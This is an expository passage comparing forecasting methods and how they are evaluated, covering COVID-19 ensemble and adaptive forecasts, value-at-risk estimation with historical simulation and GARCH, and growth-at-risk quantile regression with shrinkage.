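The Hub produced the most reliable forecast of deaths with a very simple calculation, taking the median of all the submitted values for each place, week and quantile level. (In its first weeks it used the mean.) This forecast's WIS was 39% lower than the baseline's, and it was the only forecast to beat the baseline in every location. It ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time, although it was the best forecast less often than any other model.

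Suppose five teams forecast 80, 90, 100, 110 and 900 as the 0.9 quantile of next week's deaths. The median is 100, but the mean is 256. One very inaccurate model can therefore have little effect on the median, and the organisers don't have to identify it in advance. This is useful because different models did best in different phases of the pandemic.

More elaborate ways of combining the models modestly improved the accuracy of death forecasts but made it less consistent. For cases, a combination that weighted models by their past performance did no better than the plain median.

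The median's success does not show whether simple or complex models are better, because although a health official could calculate the median by hand, in 2021 it combined forecasts from about 41 models a week, many of them complex. The best single model of deaths did almost as well, with a WIS 37% below the baseline's, but nobody knew beforehand which model that would be. The result supports combining forecasts simply when others have already built the models. A hospital without access to those models would still have to choose between a baseline and a model of its own.

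### Later COVID-19 tests

In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a combination of models should change its weights as an epidemic develops. They used "bandit" algorithms, which give more weight to models that have recently done well but keep some weight on the others in case conditions change.

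The test had 12 configurations, combining three waves of US cases, short and growing data windows, and two forecast horizons for each type of window. Ten models supplied the forecasts, ranging from simple smoothing to equations for how infection spreads. Three of the adaptive combinations had the lowest average WIS, but an equal-weight average and one weighted by past WIS were competitive in several configurations. The 95% intervals covered less than 95% of outcomes on average.

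The comparison may favour the adaptive methods because Karami and colleagues used the final, corrected case counts, whereas a forecaster in 2020 would have had provisional ones. Errors in recent counts could lead an adaptive method to give the wrong models more weight, but they would not change the weights in an equal-weight average.

A test on wastewater data was more favorable to simple statistical models. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) made 133 weekly forecasts between March 2022 and September 2024, each using only the latest ten weeks of data. In most regions, ARIMA and a method that fits a smooth curve did best one and two weeks ahead. At three and four weeks, the best results came from equal-weight combinations of models that describe an epidemic as several overlapping waves.

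A straight line fitted to the same ten weeks did poorly everywhere. It was one of the easiest models to explain, but it assumes that a trend will continue, so it overshoots when an epidemic changes direction. The study did not include a flat baseline, so it can't show whether ARIMA would have beaten one.

Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, tested two complex models against a simple baseline. One model simulated how infection spreads between 16 age groups, and the other was a neural network trained to follow the same equations. Both performed better than the baseline on artificial epidemics but worse on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave.

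The artificial epidemics came from essentially the same equations as the models, so the models had the right structure. London's epidemic also depended on lockdown and on how much people moved around, which Rama and colleagues deliberately left out. The London result shows that knowing how a disease spreads may not help a short-term forecast if the model omits what is currently changing. It is not evidence against epidemic models that include lockdown and movement.

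### How slowly historical simulation reacts to a crisis

Plain historical simulation estimates a bank's value at risk, here the 0.99 quantile of its daily trading losses, from the last 250 days of data. Pritsker used the 1987 crash to show how little this estimate can change after a disaster.

The calculations in the table show how long the problem can last if losses are normally distributed and their volatility suddenly doubles. They compare plain historical simulation with the filtered version, which rescales past losses using GARCH. The GARCH parameters are those that Gerlach and colleagues used in their simulations, and the figures exclude random variation in both estimates.

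| Trading days since volatility doubled | Chance of exceeding the plain estimate | Chance of exceeding the rescaled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| 25 | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 125 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 250 | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The chance of a loss above the estimate should be 1% throughout. In the first 50 days, the bank would expect about four losses above the plain estimate and about one above the rescaled estimate. With the plain method, it would expect a fifth such loss within about four months, which would be enough to put it in the regulators' amber zone.

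GARCH adjusts faster because it responds to each large loss immediately. It is slightly worse after a full year because its formula keeps pulling its volatility estimate back towards the old average, although the bank could correct this by re-estimating the parameters. If volatility has been stable, the plain method works well.

### GARCH and quantile-based alternatives

GARCH measures volatility with squared errors, so one very large loss can distort the estimate. Gerlach and colleagues instead rescaled losses by an estimated quantile, which helps when tails are very fat. They tested this on 500 artificial series of 3,000 daily returns for each of several distributions. Because the data were artificial, they could compare every forecast with the true risk.

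The table gives average ranks among seven methods for one-day-ahead forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall, where 1 is best. A t-distribution with fewer degrees of freedom has fatter tails.

| Method used to rescale losses | Normal | t, 5 degrees | t, 2.5 degrees | t, 2.1 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH volatility | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.75 | 7.0 |
| 0.90 quantile of losses | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
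| 0.99 quantile of losses | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

GARCH fell from first place to last even though the artificial returns followed a GARCH process, which should have helped it. But this happened with an extreme tail of 2.1 degrees of freedom, close to the 2 degrees at which the variance would be infinite, and GARCH still did best at 5 degrees. Ranks also don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. In the ten-day-ahead forecasts, the best quantile versions also beat GARCH when returns were only skewed. Rescaling by the 0.99 quantile did badly even when the bank wanted to forecast that quantile.

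Liu and Luger (2026), in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, take a similar approach. They measure volatility by the gap between a low and a high quantile of returns, and update it each day:

next gap = ω + β × latest gap + γ × size of latest error.

The formula uses the size of the error rather than its square, so a single extreme day has less influence. The method keeps the quantiles from crossing and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It often outperformed GARCH and models that jointly forecast value at risk and expected shortfall, both in simulations and on daily returns from major stock indices, including the COVID-19 period.

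Liu and Luger recommend their method as a complement to a bank's conventional models. This is reasonable because they tested it on stock indices, whereas a bank's trading book contains many kinds of investment and changes from day to day. A bank would have to test the method on its own positions before replacing any of its models.

### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk applies the idea of value at risk to a whole economy. Instead of asking how much GDP will probably grow, an economist asks how weak growth could be in the worst 5% of cases. The usual method is a linear quantile regression:

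0.05 quantile of growth = a + b × latest growth + c × financial conditions.

The usual measure of US financial conditions is an index from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that rises when borrowing becomes harder or markets are under stress. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone popularised the approach in 2019 (Surprenant, 2025, *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting*). They found that financial stress makes the distribution of growth lopsided, with very bad outcomes more likely than very good ones.

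Supporters like quantile regression because it doesn't require them to specify the distribution's shape. If the true relationship isn't linear, the regression still gives the best linear approximation to it, in a particular statistical sense.

A critic could reply that changes in the mean and volatility of growth explain the same pattern more simply. Suppose growth is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points in calm times, and that financial stress lowers the mean to 1% and raises the standard deviation to 2.4 points. The 0.05 quantile then falls from about 0% to −2.9% while the 0.95 quantile stays at about 5%, even though the distribution remains symmetric. An economist who models the mean and the volatility could therefore forecast both quantiles without quantile regression. Surprenant also cites economists who question whether modelling anything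 beyond the mean is worthwhile for macroeconomic data.

### The Bank of Canada's test on 112 US series

Surprenant, an economist at the Bank of Canada, compared the two approaches on 112 monthly US series, including employment, prices, interest rates and industrial production. The test covered January 1980 to June 2022, a period with six recessions. Each model used the series itself and the financial conditions index to forecast one to 12 months ahead, generally using the latest 400 months of data.

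The quantile model simulated future months one at a time, choosing a quantile at random for each step. Its three competitors assumed normally distributed errors, with either constant volatility, GARCH volatility, or stochastic volatility, which drifts at random. All four assumed the same kind of linear relationship for the average, so the comparison mainly tested their forecasts of the spread and the tails. The score gave most weight to quantiles far from the median.

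| Competitor | Series where the quantile model was significantly better | Series where it was significantly worse |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 25% to 50%, depending on the horizon | About 5% to 10% |
| GARCH | About 25% | About 18% at one month, 5% to 10% at longer horizons |
| Stochastic volatility | About 10% | About 18% at one month, 5% to 10% at longer horizons |

The quantile model clearly beat constant volatility, often by 10% to 30%. Its advantage over GARCH was smaller and mostly in the labour market and in interest and exchange rates. It did about as well as stochastic volatility, but at one month it did worse more often than better. Surprenant's conclusion that it almost never does significantly worse is therefore too favourable for one-month forecasts. For most series, neither the quantile model nor the volatility models had a significant advantage.

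A central bank might still choose the quantile model because other models rarely beat it by a wide margin. When one did beat it by more than 10%, it was usually a stochastic volatility model, and the forecasts were of some prices, interest rates and exchange rates.

The quantile model had no special advantage in recession months, when it was statistically indistinguishable from its competitors in 75% to 85% of cases. The test covered only six recessions, so it may have missed a real difference, but it provides little support for choosing quantile regression specifically to forecast crises.

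A joint test of the rate and timing of values outside the 90% interval also rejected the quantile model for over 90% of the series. The main reason was that these misses came in clusters, whereas a miss one month should not make another more likely the next. A policymaker who has just seen a miss should therefore expect the next interval to have less than a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

Surprenant then added summaries of all 112 series to the model. This significantly improved the forecasts in about 13% of cases, mostly in the labour market, but made little difference elsewhere. Summaries designed to capture the tails also reduced the clustering, which suggests that the small model lacked some information about when risk was changing.

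### When more predictors need a different method

A growth-at-risk regression has data on very few bad quarters. Forty years contain 160 quarters, of which about eight fall at or below the 0.05 quantile. A regression with three coefficients therefore has about 2.7 of these quarters per coefficient. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Specification Choices in Quantile Regression for Empirical Macroeconomics*, cite a rule of thumb that standard quantile regression needs at least 15 to 20 per coefficient.

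In their Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, Carriero and colleagues tested whether shrinkage (pulling uncertain estimates towards more stable values) would improve forecasts of US growth, unemployment and inflation from 1985 to 2019. For growth, they used three sets of predictors, containing two, nine and 29 indicators. The first forecasts relied on about 54 quarters of data, so only about three of those quarters were in the worst 5%.

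With two predictors, shrinkage made little difference in the tails. The plain regression was good enough there, despite failing the rule of thumb, but shrinkage improved the middle quantiles by 6% to 9%.

With more predictors, shrinkage helped a great deal. The most successful method combined the indicators into a single index, designed to predict the quantile in question, and then used that index in a small quantile regression. Compared with the plain two-predictor regression, its largest gains for growth were:

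| Predictors | Upper tail, one quarter ahead | Lower tail, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24% | 22% |
| 29 | 26% | 30% |

The additional indicators therefore contained useful information, but a plain regression with 29 of them would have had far more coefficients than bad quarters. The index let the economists use that information while estimating only a few coefficients in the final step. Its loss in forecasting the upper tail of unemployment a year ahead was up to 40% lower than that of a plain regression on the same predictors.

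Three years ahead, the index's tail forecasts for unemployment and inflation could swing sharply from one quarter to the next, which would make them awkward for a central bank to explain. Other forms of shrinkage usually gave smaller gains, and a standard fixed amount of shrinkage worked about as well as an amount estimated from the data. Carriero and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses plain quantile regression should at least compare it with one version that includes shrinkage.
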